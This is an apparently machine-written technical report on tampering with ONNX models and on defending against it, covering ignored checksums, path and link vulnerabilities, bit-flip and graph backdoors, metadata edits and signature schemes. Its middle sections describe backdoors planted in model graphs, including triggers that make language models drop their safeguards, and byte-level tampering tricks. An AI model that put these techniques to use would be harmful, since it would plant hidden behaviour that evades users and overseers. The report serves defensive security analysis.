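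*ONNX External Data* states that neither test involves breaking into a computer or running foreign code. The attacker already has permission to write to weights.bin, which is realistic for someone who controls a mirror or a shared drive.

The same page wrongly says that CVE-2024-5187 was an earlier report of onnx loading weights with an incorrect checksum, and that the fix now enforces any checksum present. NVD's *CVE-2024-5187 Detail* describes a different flaw, in a function that downloads models with test data. A malicious tar archive could make that function overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. The title of the original record, MITRE's *Arbitrary File Overwrite in download_model_with_test_data in onnx/onnx* (2024), also refers to overwriting files. A publisher who believed the page might add a checksum and assume that onnx would enforce it.

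### The fixes of 2026 control which file the loader opens

ONNX did a lot of security work on external data in 2026, but on problems other than tamper protection. For example, a model's location field is untrusted input, and a loader that uses it without checking may open a file unrelated to the model.

The simplest trick is a path such as ../../secret.txt, which leads out of the model's folder. A symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another path, is harder to spot because weights.bin can look like part of the model but lead to a password file. OSV's *GHSA-p433-9wv8-28xj* (2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-34447, in onnx's loading code. A hard link is a second name for the same file on disk and looks like an ordinary file. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026), onnx versions before 1.21.0 checked for symbolic links but not hard links.

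Debian's *CVE-2026-49114* describes an attack that takes effect when a victim saves a model. An attacker who can write to the destination folder first places a symbolic link there, under the name the weights file will have. ONNX versions before 1.21.0 followed the link and appended the weights to whatever file it pointed to, such as the list of keys accepted for logging in to the victim's account. If the attacker also supplied the model, they could choose the appended bytes. In early December 2026, Debian still listed its onnx packages, versions 1.12.0 to 1.20.0, as vulnerable, although it rated the problem as minor for its stable release.

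CVE-2026-34445 concerns the keys in external_data. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2240* (2026) explains that the loader used to copy every key into a Python object without checking its name, which let a crafted model overwrite the object's internal properties. Version 1.21.0 fixed this. The May 2026 code accepts only basepath and the four keys in the specification, and ignores any others with a warning. So the developers reviewed the lines that read the checksum and kept it as a permitted key, but did not add code to compare it with the data file.

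ONNX's *External Data Security* sets out the resulting defence in four layers:

1. The code resolves the path, including any symbolic links, and tests whether the result is still inside the model's folder.
2. It refuses the file if the last part of the path is a symbolic link.
3. It opens the file in a way that prevents a swap between the check and the opening. On recent Linux systems, the kernel does both in one step. On others, the code compares the opened file with the one it checked.
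4. It refuses a file that has more than one hard link.

Reading uses all four layers, but writing uses only layers 1 and 3 because the file may not exist yet. The checker doesn't open the weights, so it skips layer 3. The loader then checks that the stated offset and length fit inside the file. Without this check, a stated length of several petabytes could exhaust the computer's memory, even if the weights file were tiny.

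The bank's altered weights.bin passes all of these checks because it is an ordinary file in the right folder, has one name on disk and is still 104 bytes long. The checks do a good job of protecting the computer's other files from the model, in line with the boundary in ONNX's assurance case, but they include no record of what the weights should be and so cannot detect the change.

Other programs have different rules about where weights may be stored. Hugging Face's download software keeps a model's files in one folder and puts symbolic links to them in another. ONNX Runtime's *Enable Robust Symlink Support for External Data (HF Cache Support)* therefore accepts weights from either the folder containing the link to the model or the folder containing the real model file. onnx should refuse the same links under its own rules.

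A separate ONNX library for inspecting and transforming models, onnx-ir, allows symbolic links that stay inside the folder. The ONNX project warns that onnx-ir skips all its path checks if the caller leaves the folder setting, base_dir, at its default, an empty value.

ONNX Runtime has also tightened its checks. *Validate sparse tensor external file paths* extends the path test to sparse arrays, which store only their non-zero values. *Add validation of onnx::TensorProto data size before allocation* checks that the weights file is large enough for the array. Neither change tests whether the stored values are correct.

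### Would a compulsory checksum solve it?

If every pointer had to include a SHA-256 digest of the weights file, and loaders refused any file that didn't match, the attacker who overwrote four bytes of weights.bin would fail. But an attacker who could also write to model.onnx, where the digest is stored, would update it too, as with a digest in the download folder.

A signature over model.onnx closes that gap because it also covers the digest. The table gives the result for each kind of attacker, assuming that the user has the right public key and refuses files that fail the check:

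| The attacker can change | Checked digest only | Signature over model.onnx only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.bin | detected | not detected | detected |
| model.onnx | not detected | detected | detected |
| both files | not detected | not detected, if only weights.bin changes | detected |

With both in place, the signature protects model.onnx, which in turn protects the weights, so a publisher could secure many gigabytes of weights by signing a file of a few megabytes. Protecting a tokenizer or configuration file would still require a signed list of all the files, because model.onnx contains no pointer to either.

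The repair could also be slow, because the specification defines the checksum over the whole weights file, and ONNX's loader opens that file afresh for each array. If the loader verified the checksum each time, it would hash 4.2 TB to load a model with 300 arrays in a 14 GB file. It could hash the file once and remember the result, but then it would have to make sure that nobody changes the file before it reads the last array. A separate digest of each array's bytes would be better, because the loader could check exactly the bytes it is about to use and would need only one pass over the weights in total.

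Some programs map the weights file into memory, so the operating system reads parts of it from disk only when the model needs them. ONNX recommends placing arrays at multiples of the system's page size to support this. Checking a digest requires reading the whole file first, which slows loading. A bank can easily accept that delay, but it may be too long for a phone app that should open at once.

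Requiring a digest would also block existing models from loading, since ONNX's saving code has not been writing one. The change would need a transition period in which loaders only warn about a missing digest, before they start refusing models without one.

For a model under 2 GiB, a publisher can avoid this problem by putting the weights back into the main file. Calling onnx.load and then onnx.save does this, because the loader marks the arrays as internal once it has read them. A digest or signature over the new model.onnx then covers every weight. The publisher should start from a copy known to be good, because the signature would also cover any weights an attacker had already changed.

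### Does it matter that the checksum is SHA-1?

The checksum's hash function makes no difference while loaders ignore the checksum. It would matter if they started to check it, because attackers can construct SHA-1 collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same digest. In 2017 researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two PDF files that collide in this way. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin demonstrated a more flexible attack, in which the two files can begin with different contents chosen by the attacker.

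A collision requires the attacker to prepare both files. An attacker who wants to replace a publisher's finished weights on a mirror must instead make a different file that matches an existing digest, which is much harder. Nobody has published a practical way to do this for SHA-1, so a checked SHA-1 digest in a signed model.onnx would still stop an ordinary attacker in the distribution channel.

A signed SHA-1 checksum would not stop the person who made the weights. Suppose a contractor trains the network for the bank and prepares two weights files, one unaltered and one with the altered B2. The contractor adds a short run of calculated bytes to the end of each so that both have the same SHA-1 digest. ONNX's loader ignores the extra bytes because the pointers specify where each array ends. The bank tests the unaltered file, records its digest in model.onnx and signs model.onnx. Later the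 contractor swaps the weights file on the server. The signature is still valid and the checksum still matches, but the bank is running a model it never tested.

SHA-256 has no known collisions, so using it would rule out this trick. Switching would take a little care because the key is called "checksum" and the key-value pair doesn't name the hash function. Putting SHA-256 values under the old key would make a model fail in any program that follows the current specification and expects SHA-1. A new key would be safer for compatibility because the May 2026 code would ignore it with a warning and load the model, though without checking the weights.

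## What can be changed in a model, and how well does the change hide?

So far the attacker has mostly overwritten single numbers in the bank's network. Someone with write access to a model can also alter its graph or its descriptive text. These edits leave different traces, so a test that detects one kind can miss the others.

### Changing one bit of a weight

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit s, eight exponent bits e and 23 fraction bits m. Its value is

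(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m / 2^23)

For −1.0, s is 1, e is 127 and m is 0. Changing s to 0 gives +1.0. ONNX stores the lowest byte first, so the sign is the leading bit of the last byte:

| Value | Bytes in the file | Last byte in binary |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 00 00 80 BF | 10111111 |
| +1.0 | 00 00 80 3F | 00111111 |

Suppose a simple fraud filter computes a weighted sum t of facts about a payment, adds a bias of −1.0 and accepts the payment if the result is above zero. It therefore accepts payments with t above 1. If someone flips the sign bit of the bias, it accepts every payment with t above −1:

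| t | Result with bias −1.0 | Result with bias +1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0, accept | 3.0, accept |
| 0.4 | −0.6, block | 1.4, accept |
| −0.5 | −1.5, block | 0.5, accept |
| −3.0 | −4.0, block | −2.0, block |

The file size doesn't change, because each 32-bit float takes four bytes whatever its value. *Protobuf format applied to ONNX*, from the documentation of onnx_light, a library that reads and writes ONNX files, explains that modern exporters almost always store weights in raw_data. The older float_data field also uses four bytes per number. The parser, the checker and shape inference accept the new bias, as they did the new B2.

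Only payments with t between −1 and 1 get a different answer. A tester who tries a few obviously good and a few obviously fraudulent payments won't notice the change. A test on thousands of ordinary payments would probably show that the filter now accepts more of them, if someone kept the earlier results.

In a large network, most single bit flips have no noticeable effect. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped sign bits in 48 image classifiers. For many of these, even 100,000 random flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. But two carefully chosen flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by 99.8% of its original value, to about the level of guessing among 1,000 categories. Two flips also reduced the score of a language model with 30 billion weights from 78% to 0% on a test. The attacker needs write access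 to the weights but no training data.

Such an edit changes very little of the file, but its effect is obvious when the model is used. Galil and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the victim can't easily trace the failure to its cause, though they accept that the victim may notice the failure.

A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model therefore passes ordinary tests. An attacker can create a backdoor by training the model further on examples that pair the trigger with a wrong label. This changes many weights but no nodes or shapes, so the model still passes the format checks. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a result by Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoored weights are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones. Even someone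 with full access to such a model may therefore find nothing by inspecting it. But comparing the file's digest with a trusted one still exposes the change.

### Adding a path to the graph

A graph edit adds, removes or reconnects nodes. Each added node is a new record, so the file normally grows slightly. A Relu node with one-letter names for its input and output takes 14 bytes, too few to notice in a 100-megabyte file. The checker accepts the result if the graph is still well-formed.

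An attacker can use such an edit to build a backdoor into the graph itself by adding a path that has no effect on ordinary inputs but controls the output when the trigger is present. Retraining can remove a backdoor stored in the weights, but it does not change the list of nodes.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced the idea, compared an architectural backdoor with two kinds stored in weights. The researchers retrained each network from scratch on a different dataset, 50 times per model. Both weight backdoors disappeared. In the network with the altered architecture, the trigger still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing, about an eighth of its normal value. Childress and colleagues report a similar result from a later study by Langford and colleagues, in which an architectural backdoor still worked in 96.2% of cases after clean retraining and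 a conventional one in under 2%.

HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI models, calls its version of the technique ShadowLogic. Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, tested it in August 2025 on a small network that decides whether a security camera's picture contains a person. They made two backdoored versions meant to output "no person" when the trigger was present. One had an extra path in its architecture. They made the other by fine-tuning (brief additional training) on data in which 30% of the pictures of people had the trigger and a false label. They then fine-tuned both on clean data, as a company might do with a downloaded model.

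| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no backdoor | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| ShadowLogic backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Fine-tuned backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The last row should be read against the first, where the base model already gave the attacker's answer on 36.16% of images with the trigger, presumably because it often misses people anyway. The fine-tuned backdoor's rate started 37.66 percentage points above that and ended 0.48 points below it. Ring and Divyanshu write that the backdoor's efficacy "more than halved" and that longer training would weaken it further, but by this measure it already had no effect.

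The two ShadowLogic results follow largely from the design. Without the trigger, the network computes what it did before, so clean accuracy can't change. With the trigger, the added path sets the output regardless of the weights, so retraining them doesn't remove the backdoor. The fine-tuned backdoor was also easier to notice from the start because it lowered clean accuracy by more than nine points.

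The researchers added the path in PyTorch and then exported the model to ONNX. The backdoor still worked after the export and after conversion to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for running models on its chips. Because the path was added before export, the experiment represents an attacker at the publisher. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) edited the ONNX graphs of two language models directly, so that a trigger phrase made the models drop their safeguards. This raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to 62% and 70%.

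### How far does this evidence reach?

All these attacks require write access to the model or to the tools that build it. HiddenLayer's evidence comes from only a few models. SecurityWeek's *ShadowLogic Attack Targets AI Model Graphs to Create Codeless Backdoors* describes the company's first report, which covered one image classifier, one object detector and one small language model. From these, HiddenLayer concluded that no kind of AI system was immune. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its August 2025 post ends by recommending HiddenLayer's own scanner.

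Academic work supports the basic claim, however. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, describes an attack that also edits ONNX graphs. It exploits batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together to save time. A few added operators copy values from one user's part of the batch to another's, so an attacker who sends a request containing the trigger can receive another user's answer or replace it. This work is independent of HiddenLayer but not of the 2022 paper, since Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both papers.

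Küchler and colleagues also built a checker for this kind of leak. It labels each input with its owner and follows the labels through every operator in the graph. If an output carries another user's label, the model may leak. They ran it on 1,680 public ONNX files:

| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| proved free of leaks between users, for the tested input sizes | 361 |
| leak between users | 269 |
| neither result | 1,050 |

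The 269 leaks came from DynamicQuantizeLinear, a standard operator that converts fractions to whole numbers from 0 to 255, and not from tampering. The operator sets the step size from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If the values range from −1 to 1, the step is 2/255, about 0.008. If one user's input raises the maximum to 9, the step becomes about 0.039 for everyone, and other users' results may shift slightly. This leak would be hard to exploit, and it shows that a suspicious connection in a graph can have an innocent cause.

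### Editing the descriptive text

Changing a model's metadata_props does not change the output ONNX Runtime computes for a given input, and the checker tests this list only for duplicate keys. But the application that uses the model may act on the metadata.

Ultralytics' loader for its YOLO object detectors reads the metadata from an ONNX file and applies it. Its separate library for the Rust programming language automatically takes the class names, task type and input size from the metadata. Deepness' *Adding metadata to ONNX model* describes a plugin that runs models inside the mapping program QGIS and reads class names, confidence thresholds and the numbers for scaling the input image. In the documentation's example, class 1 is "building" and class 2 is "woodland". Swapping the two words makes the plugin label buildings as woodland, although the network's output and the file size stay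 the same.

A changed confidence threshold is harder to spot than a town labelled as forest, which someone who knows the area would soon notice. The example threshold for object detection is 0.6, so the plugin keeps detections with a confidence of about 60% or more. If an attacker raises it to 0.99, most objects may disappear from the map, and the user may assume that the network detected nothing there.

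An attacker can also alter the network's input by changing the metadata. ONNX's *Metadata* defines experimental keys that specify how an application should prepare images. If the attacker changes Rgb8 to Bgr8, an application that follows the key puts the red values in the network's blue channel. Changing the pixel range from 0–1 to 0–255 makes the inputs up to 255 times too large. In both cases the results are wrong even though the graph and weights are unchanged.

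### Looking for the change

A user with a trusted copy of the original can find any of these edits, but the method of comparison matters:

| Comparison with the original | Changed weight | Added node | Changed metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 digest of every file | found | found | found |
| nodes and connections only | missed | found | missed |
| accuracy on ordinary inputs | found if the damage is broad | missed if the path stays inactive | found only if the test uses the application that reads it |

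"Every file" includes any separate weights file. Any added node changes the digest of the whole ONNX file. Schulz and colleagues write that traditional checksums are ineffective against graph edits because the learned parameters don't change, but this is true only of a checksum over the weights alone. Running time is a poor clue to tampering, since their backdoor added only about 5 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond response.

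In Ring and Divyanshu's diagrams, the change is easy to see next to the original, because the clean network is a single chain of operations and the altered one has extra branches. Childress and colleagues warn that graph comparison often fails against more elaborate backdoors, but an exact comparison with the original file still shows every added node. Comparison is harder when a converter or optimiser has legitimately rewritten the graph, because the user then has to decide which differences are harmless.

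Without an original, the user has to recognise malicious logic by its appearance, and people are bad at this. In the study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added path. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a test in which 14 people compared clean and backdoored versions of two models. Without a warning, eight preferred the backdoored version of the first model and ten preferred that of the second. After they were told that a backdoor might be present, one person found it in the first model and nobody found it in the second. Several marked harmless parts as suspicious instead. The group was small and read program code, so the result does not translate directly to ONNX graphs. But it casts doubt, at least for large models, on the advice in Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200* that looking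 at a graph in Netron helps identify a backdoor.

### Has anyone done this outside research?

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case outside research in which an attacker changed an ONNX model's weights, graph or metadata to alter its results. Scanners have issued many warnings, but these alone don't confirm an attack.

The largest published count is in *4M Models Scanned* (2025) by the security company Protect AI. By April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These include every kind of problem, such as files that run code when a program loads them, and the report doesn't give a separate count of graph backdoors. One passage in Childress and colleagues can give the impression that all the issues were backdoor-like graphs.

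The survey's example of a flagged ONNX file is SoccerTwos.onnx. The survey found no public analysis showing that anyone could activate a suspected backdoor of this kind, so it treats such files as suspicious but unconfirmed. The same warning can appear on models from well-known publishers. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* shows it for a model in NVIDIA's own repository, which was scanned in July 2026 and rated "Suspicious".

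In *security warning on model.onnx*, hugging-joe asked Minish Lab about such a warning on its text model. The lab replied publicly that it believed the warning was a false positive, probably due to the model's unconventional structure, and linked to its export code. This is the publisher's own opinion, but others can read and check the code. The explanation is plausible because Palo Alto Networks describes a graph backdoor as typically a parallel path from input to output, and many ordinary networks contain parallel paths, such as the connections in ResNet that skip over layers.

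JFrog, another security vendor, describes the threat in general terms in *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* and gives no real case. Childress and colleagues list real attacks on the machine-learning supply chain, including a hijacked PyTorch dependency in December 2022 and models containing malware on Hugging Face in February 2024. Those attacks involved malicious software and did not depend on changing a model's answers. The survey also lists graph backdoors from the 2024 round of TrojAI, but the organisers of this US government research programme planted them to test detection methods.

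Some real cases of tampering may have gone unnoticed. A backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, and even then the victim may take the wrong answer for an ordinary error. An investigator who suspects tampering would want to compare the file with the publisher's version, but many public models have no signed original.

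## Should a signature cover the file's bytes or the model's content?

A digest identifies the exact bytes of a file. One ONNX model can be encoded as many valid byte sequences, so two files can contain the same model but have different digests. A publisher can sign the bytes, in which case any change to them invalidates the signature, or sign the model's content, which is its graph, weights and metadata regardless of how a program encodes them.

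### One model, many encodings

An encoding is canonical if it gives each message exactly one valid sequence of bytes. According to Protocol Buffers' *Proto Serialization Is Not Canonical*, protobuf serialization "is not (and cannot be) canonical". Take the earlier start of a model, with format version 10 and a producer called "abc":

| Bytes | Difference from the original |
|---|---|
| 08 0A 12 03 61 62 63 | none |
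| 12 03 61 62 63 08 0A | the two fields are in reverse order |
| 08 07 08 0A 12 03 61 62 63 | the version appears twice, as 7 and then as 10 |
| 08 8A 00 12 03 61 62 63 | the number 10 takes two bytes |

All four decode to the same values, but each has a different SHA-256 digest. According to Protocol Buffers, a parser must accept fields in any order, and it keeps the last value if a single-valued number or string occurs more than once. In the bottom row, 8A combines the value 10 with a bit indicating that another byte follows, and that byte, 00, adds nothing to the number.

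Lists of numbers can also be encoded in more than one way. The shape of W2 in the bank's network, 4 × 2, can be encoded as 08 04 08 02, with one record per number, or as 0A 02 04 02, with one record for both.

ONNX also has more than one way to store the same weights. The record for B2's values starts with the tag 4A, for the field raw_data. Changing that byte to 22 moves the values to float_data, which, according to onnx_light, stores each 32-bit float in the same four bytes. The array still contains 0.01 and 0.02. ONNX also uses the raw_data byte format in separate weight files, so a publisher can move the weights out of model.onnx without changing their values.

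Copying a model file preserves its bytes, but decoding the model and writing it again can change them and invalidate a signature over the file. Protobuf's "deterministic" mode doesn't fully prevent this, because it guarantees the same output only from the same build of the same program. According to the Protocol Buffers documentation, a library update or different compiler settings can change the bytes. So a publisher should sign after the last save, and a user should hash the file as it arrived, before any tool re-saves it.

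### Adding bytes to the end

A protobuf file has no end marker, so the parser reads records until the bytes run out. If someone appends a second encoded ModelProto, the parser merges it into the first. It replaces single values with those from the second message, merges nested messages, and concatenates lists. For example, appending the bytes 12 03 78 62 63 changes the producer name from "abc" to "xbc" and leaves every original byte in place.

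Appending four bytes to a model file can change the model's results. If a model imports version 12 of the standard operator set, appending 42 02 10 0D adds an entry for version 13 to opset_import. According to the comments in the ONNX schema, nodes use the highest version imported. Version 13 changed Softmax, the operator that turns scores into probabilities. Given a 1 × 2 × 2 array of zeros and default settings, the older Softmax spreads the probability over all four numbers and returns 0.25 for each, while the newer one treats each row separately and returns 0.5 for each.

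A signature therefore has to cover the file up to its last byte. If a verifier hashed only as many bytes as the file had when the publisher signed it, it would accept the file with the four extra bytes.

### Three designs compared

A publisher could sign the exact bytes, sign a normalised description of the content, or put a signature inside the file, in metadata_props.

| | Exact bytes | Normalised content | Signature in metadata_props |
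|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer hashes | every byte of every file | a fixed description of the model, with a digest of each array | the model without its signature entry |
| How a verifier recomputes the hash | hashes the files as received | decodes the model and runs the same normaliser | removes the entry and hashes the rest |
| Harmless changes that break it | re-saving with different bytes, moving weights to another file | differences that the normaliser keeps, such as renamed values | re-saving with different bytes |
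| Harmful changes that a faulty tool might miss | changes to files outside the signed list | changes to anything the normaliser drops or merges | changes to anything removed along with the entry, or to separate weight files |
| Status for ONNX | in use | proposal; no standard normal form | proposal; no standard key |

The OMS format covers the bytes by signing a list of file digests. A major advantage of signing bytes is that the verifier doesn't need to interpret the model. It needs only a hash function and can reject an altered file before any parser reads it.

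The designs also fail differently. If harmless re-saving breaks a byte signature, the user rejects a good file and has to download it again. With a content signature, a bug in the normaliser may lead the user to accept a bad file. That is much worse for a publisher who wants users to detect tampering, so byte signatures are the better default. Content digests are still useful for checking whether two files with different bytes contain the same model.

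### Writing a normaliser

A normaliser turns every encoding of a model into one agreed description. For ONNX, it could work like this:

1. Decode the file and refuse it if it contains unknown fields, duplicate keys or a format version that the normaliser doesn't support.
2. For each array, hash the name, data type, shape and values, with the values in raw_data's byte format wherever the file keeps them.
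3. List the nodes with their operators, inputs, outputs and attributes, and treat graphs inside attributes in the same way.
4. Sort the initializers by name, the metadata by key and the functions by identifier.
5. Write all of this, along with the remaining fields, in a fixed format and hash the result.

A normaliser can safely sort the initializers, because the ONNX specification leaves their order open, but it can't sort a node's inputs, since A − B and B − A are different calculations. If two nodes don't depend on each other, either can come first, so the normaliser could also put them in a standard order. It is simpler to keep the order in the file and accept that swapping such nodes breaks the signature.

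A hash of a model's content can miss changes if it isn't computed from the exact stored weights. For example, a developer might use the NumPy library to turn each array into text and hash the text. For arrays with more than 1,000 numbers, NumPy by default prints only a few at the edges and replaces the rest with dots, so the digest would miss a change to almost any weight in a large model. Comparing numbers by value is also risky because 0 and −0 count as equal, but dividing 1 by them gives plus and minus infinity. Hashing the stored bits avoids both problems.

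Unknown fields are the hardest part of the content to normalise. ONNX's parser preserves them, but a normaliser can't put them in standard form because the encoding doesn't fully specify their types. For example, nested messages and raw bytes share a wire type, so the content 08 8A 00 could be a nested message containing the number 10 or three arbitrary bytes. Shortening it to 08 0A would keep the message's meaning but change the raw data.

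Dropping unknown fields would be dangerous. ONNX added functions to the format with version 8, in July 2021, and stores them in field 25. A normaliser written before then would not recognise that field. If it dropped the field, it would compute the same hash for a model whose Double function adds the input to itself and for one whose Double function squares it. A newer loader on the same machine would run the altered function.

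The Protocol Buffers documentation advises against generic fingerprinting for this reason, and recommends that developers write their own function that names every field it covers. Reviewers can then see which fields are left out, but someone has to maintain the list. Version 11 of the format, for example, added layouts for running a model on several devices. A normaliser that rejects unknown fields would reject models that use these layouts until its developers updated it, which is inconvenient but safe.

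Duplicate keys can make two programs read the same file differently. ONNX stores metadata as a list of key-value pairs instead of a protobuf map, to stay compatible with an older version of protobuf. The schema forbids duplicate keys, but onnx.load doesn't enforce this. Suppose the publisher signed a detection threshold of 0.6, and an attacker inserts a pair with the same key and the value 0.99 before the original pair. If a normaliser copies the list into a Python dictionary, it keeps the last value, 0.6, so the signature verifies even though an application that stops at the first match uses 0.99.

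Functions raise a similar problem with identifiers. Up to version 9 of the format, a function is identified by its name and domain. Version 10 added a third part, called overload, so a model can contain two functions with the same name and domain. A normaliser that still uses the two-part identifier would merge them and might leave one body out of the hash.

Even a correct digest of a function doesn't guarantee that the function will run, because a loader may use its own implementation instead. If a function in the file has the same identifier as a standard operator, the schema lets each loader use the function, use the operator or report an error, so two loaders could compute different results from the same validly signed file. Byte signatures have this problem too, and publishers can avoid it by not reusing the identifiers of standard operators.

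Outside ONNX, developers have tried to define canonical subsets of protobuf. Cosmos' *ADR 027* (2020), a blockchain project's proposal that is still marked "Proposed", sets out serialization rules that should give the same bytes in every programming language, so that programs can sign messages. The rules in *canonical proto3* also serve cryptographic uses. They always omit fields with default values, so a model version of 0 would always be left out, never written as 28 00. They exclude protobuf's maps as too problematic to support, which would be no obstacle for ONNX. Rules like these could fix the order of fields and the length of numbers, but ONNX would have to add its own rule to make raw_data and float_data equivalent.

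### Putting the signature inside the file

A signature stored in metadata_props can't cover itself, so the signer has to leave it out of the hash, and the verifier has to leave out exactly the same part.

The obvious way to handle a signature stored in the model file is to load the model, delete the signature entry, serialize the rest and hash it. This depends on the signer's and verifier's software producing the same bytes, which protobuf doesn't guarantee. The method works in a quick test on one computer, but a library update on the verifier's side could make every signature fail.

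Protobuf's merging rule allows a sturdier layout. Since appending a record to a ModelProto adds an entry to a list, the signer can hash the finished file and append the signature as one more metadata entry. With a 64-byte signature written as 88 characters of text and the key com.example.signature, the record looks like this:

| Part | Bytes |
|---|---|
| tag for metadata_props and length of the entry | 72 71 |
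| tag, length and text of the key | 0A 15, then 21 bytes |
| tag, length and text of the signature | 12 58, then 88 bytes |

The record always takes 115 bytes. A verifier confirms that the last 115 bytes of the file have this exact form, hashes everything before them and checks the signature against that hash. It can do this without parsing the untrusted model, which it would have to do first if the entry could be anywhere in the message. Old loaders would read the record as an ordinary metadata entry and run the model as before.

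This is only a sketch, and no ONNX standard defines such a record. ONNX recommends starting private metadata keys with a reversed domain name, which would prevent clashes with other tools but would not give all loaders a common key to check.

The rule for what the signature leaves out must be narrow. If the verifier ignored every key that starts with com.example, an attacker could add com.example.threshold, and an application might read it. Re-saving the model can still break the signature, because the writing program may move the signature entry or re-encode the rest of the file. The entry then stays in the file but no longer verifies. If the weights are in a separate file, the main file must also contain a digest of them, and the loader must check it.

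### A hash tree over the weights

A digest of a 14 GB file can confirm the weights only after the verifier has read all 14 GB. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, allows it to check parts separately. For the four arrays in the bank's network, with H for SHA-256 and | for joining bytes, it looks like this:

- a = H(0 | W1), b = H(0 | B1), c = H(0 | W2), d = H(0 | B2)
- e = H(1 | a | b), f = H(1 | c | d)
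- root = H(1 | e | f)

Here W1 stands for the array's name, type and shape as well as its values. The prefixes 0 and 1 prevent an attacker from passing off a pair of digests as an array. The publisher signs the root.

A program that has loaded only B2 can check it with two extra digests, c and e. It computes d from B2, f from c and d, and the root from e and f, then compares the result with the signed root. If B2 starts with 5 instead of 0.01, the comparison fails. For 300 arrays, each check needs at most nine extra digests, or 288 bytes.

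With a separate digest for each array, a loader can check each one just before using it, and a device can download one updated layer and confirm that it belongs to the signed model. If a check of the whole model fails, comparing the digests with the publisher's shows which array changed.

However, a signed flat list of array digests does nearly all of this and is simpler. For 300 arrays, the list takes only 9,600 bytes. The tree is more useful for much smaller pieces, such as the 4,096-byte pages in which many computers map files into memory. A 14 GB weights file has about 3.4 million pages, so the list would take 109 MB. With a tree, checking one page takes 22 digests, or 704 bytes.

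The signature must also cover the graph, because an attacker could otherwise leave all 300 arrays unchanged and add nodes that change the output. One solution is to sign H(1 | graph digest | root), with the operator sets, functions and metadata included in the graph digest. ONNX doesn't define such a tree, so a publisher who wanted one would need to write both the signing tool and the loader that checks the arrays.

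### Does the graph need its own hash?

Schulz and colleagues, who built the ShadowLogic backdoors in language models, recommend that publishers defend against tampering by hashing or signing the full graph definition, so that any change in the connections or the order of operators invalidates the signature. They also propose a public registry of graph hashes for trusted releases, and automatic comparisons whenever a company redeploys a model. The paper doesn't include a tool that implements these recommendations.

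The claim that traditional checksums are ineffective is true only of checksums that cover just the weights. A user who has the publisher's digest of the complete file can detect ShadowLogic without a special graph hash.

A separate graph hash is more useful when the weights are supposed to change. If a company fine-tunes a model every month, each version has a new file digest, but the graph should stay the same. Comparing hashes of the nodes and connections would reveal any path added between versions, which is the kind of backdoor that survives fine-tuning. The hash should also cover attributes and small constants, because these can determine which branch of the graph runs.

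If a developer takes "graph definition" to mean only field 7 of ModelProto, the hash leaves out the functions in field 25 and the operator versions in field 8. An attacker could then change the function Double to square its input without changing the graph hash.

Different exporter versions, precision settings or input sizes may turn the same PyTorch model into different graphs, so the proposed registry would need an entry for every combination in common use. Users could not tell from a missing entry whether a model is safe, and they would also need a reason to trust whoever maintains the registry. For a fixed release, a publisher's signature over the files gives the same protection with less work.

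### Why converted models need a new signature

Optimisation, quantisation and conversion change the model itself as well as its encoding. For example, a common optimisation merges two operations into one. Suppose the first computes y = 2x + 1 and the second, a batch normalisation, computes 3(y − 1)/2 + 0.5. Together they compute 3x + 0.5, so an optimiser can replace both with a single operation that has weight 3 and bias 0.5. This removes a node and changes the stored numbers. The results are identical in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ slightly in a real network.

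Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits and deliberately changes their values. With steps of 2/255 (about 0.0078), the value 0.01 in B2 rounds to one step, 0.0078, and 0.02 rounds to three steps, 0.0235.

A normaliser should not treat the original and converted models as identical. If it ignored small differences in the weights, it would also ignore small malicious ones, and proving that two differently structured graphs always give the same output is infeasible for most real models. The converted model therefore needs a new signature. Whoever converts it should verify the original, compare the results of both versions and sign the new file with their own key. For example, a company that quantises a downloaded model can't reuse the publisher's signature, because the publisher never saw the new file. A signed record of the conversion can link the two files.

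The comparison is necessary because optimisers have bugs. Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *DiTOX*, tested the ONNX Optimizer, the ONNX project's own tool for simplifying graphs. Earlier versions of the paper called their test system OODTE. They took 130 models from the ONNX Model Hub, optimised each one and ran both versions on the same inputs, including 5,500 images for the vision models. When the outputs differed, they applied the optimiser's 47 passes one at a time to find the cause. (A pass is one kind of rewriting, such as merging two operations.)

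With the default settings, 12 models, or 9.2%, crashed the optimiser or came out unusable. The other results varied by type of model:

| Type | Models tested | Models with different outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 93 | 28 |
| Object detection and segmentation | 30 | 5 |
| Text | 7 | 1, by a negligible amount |

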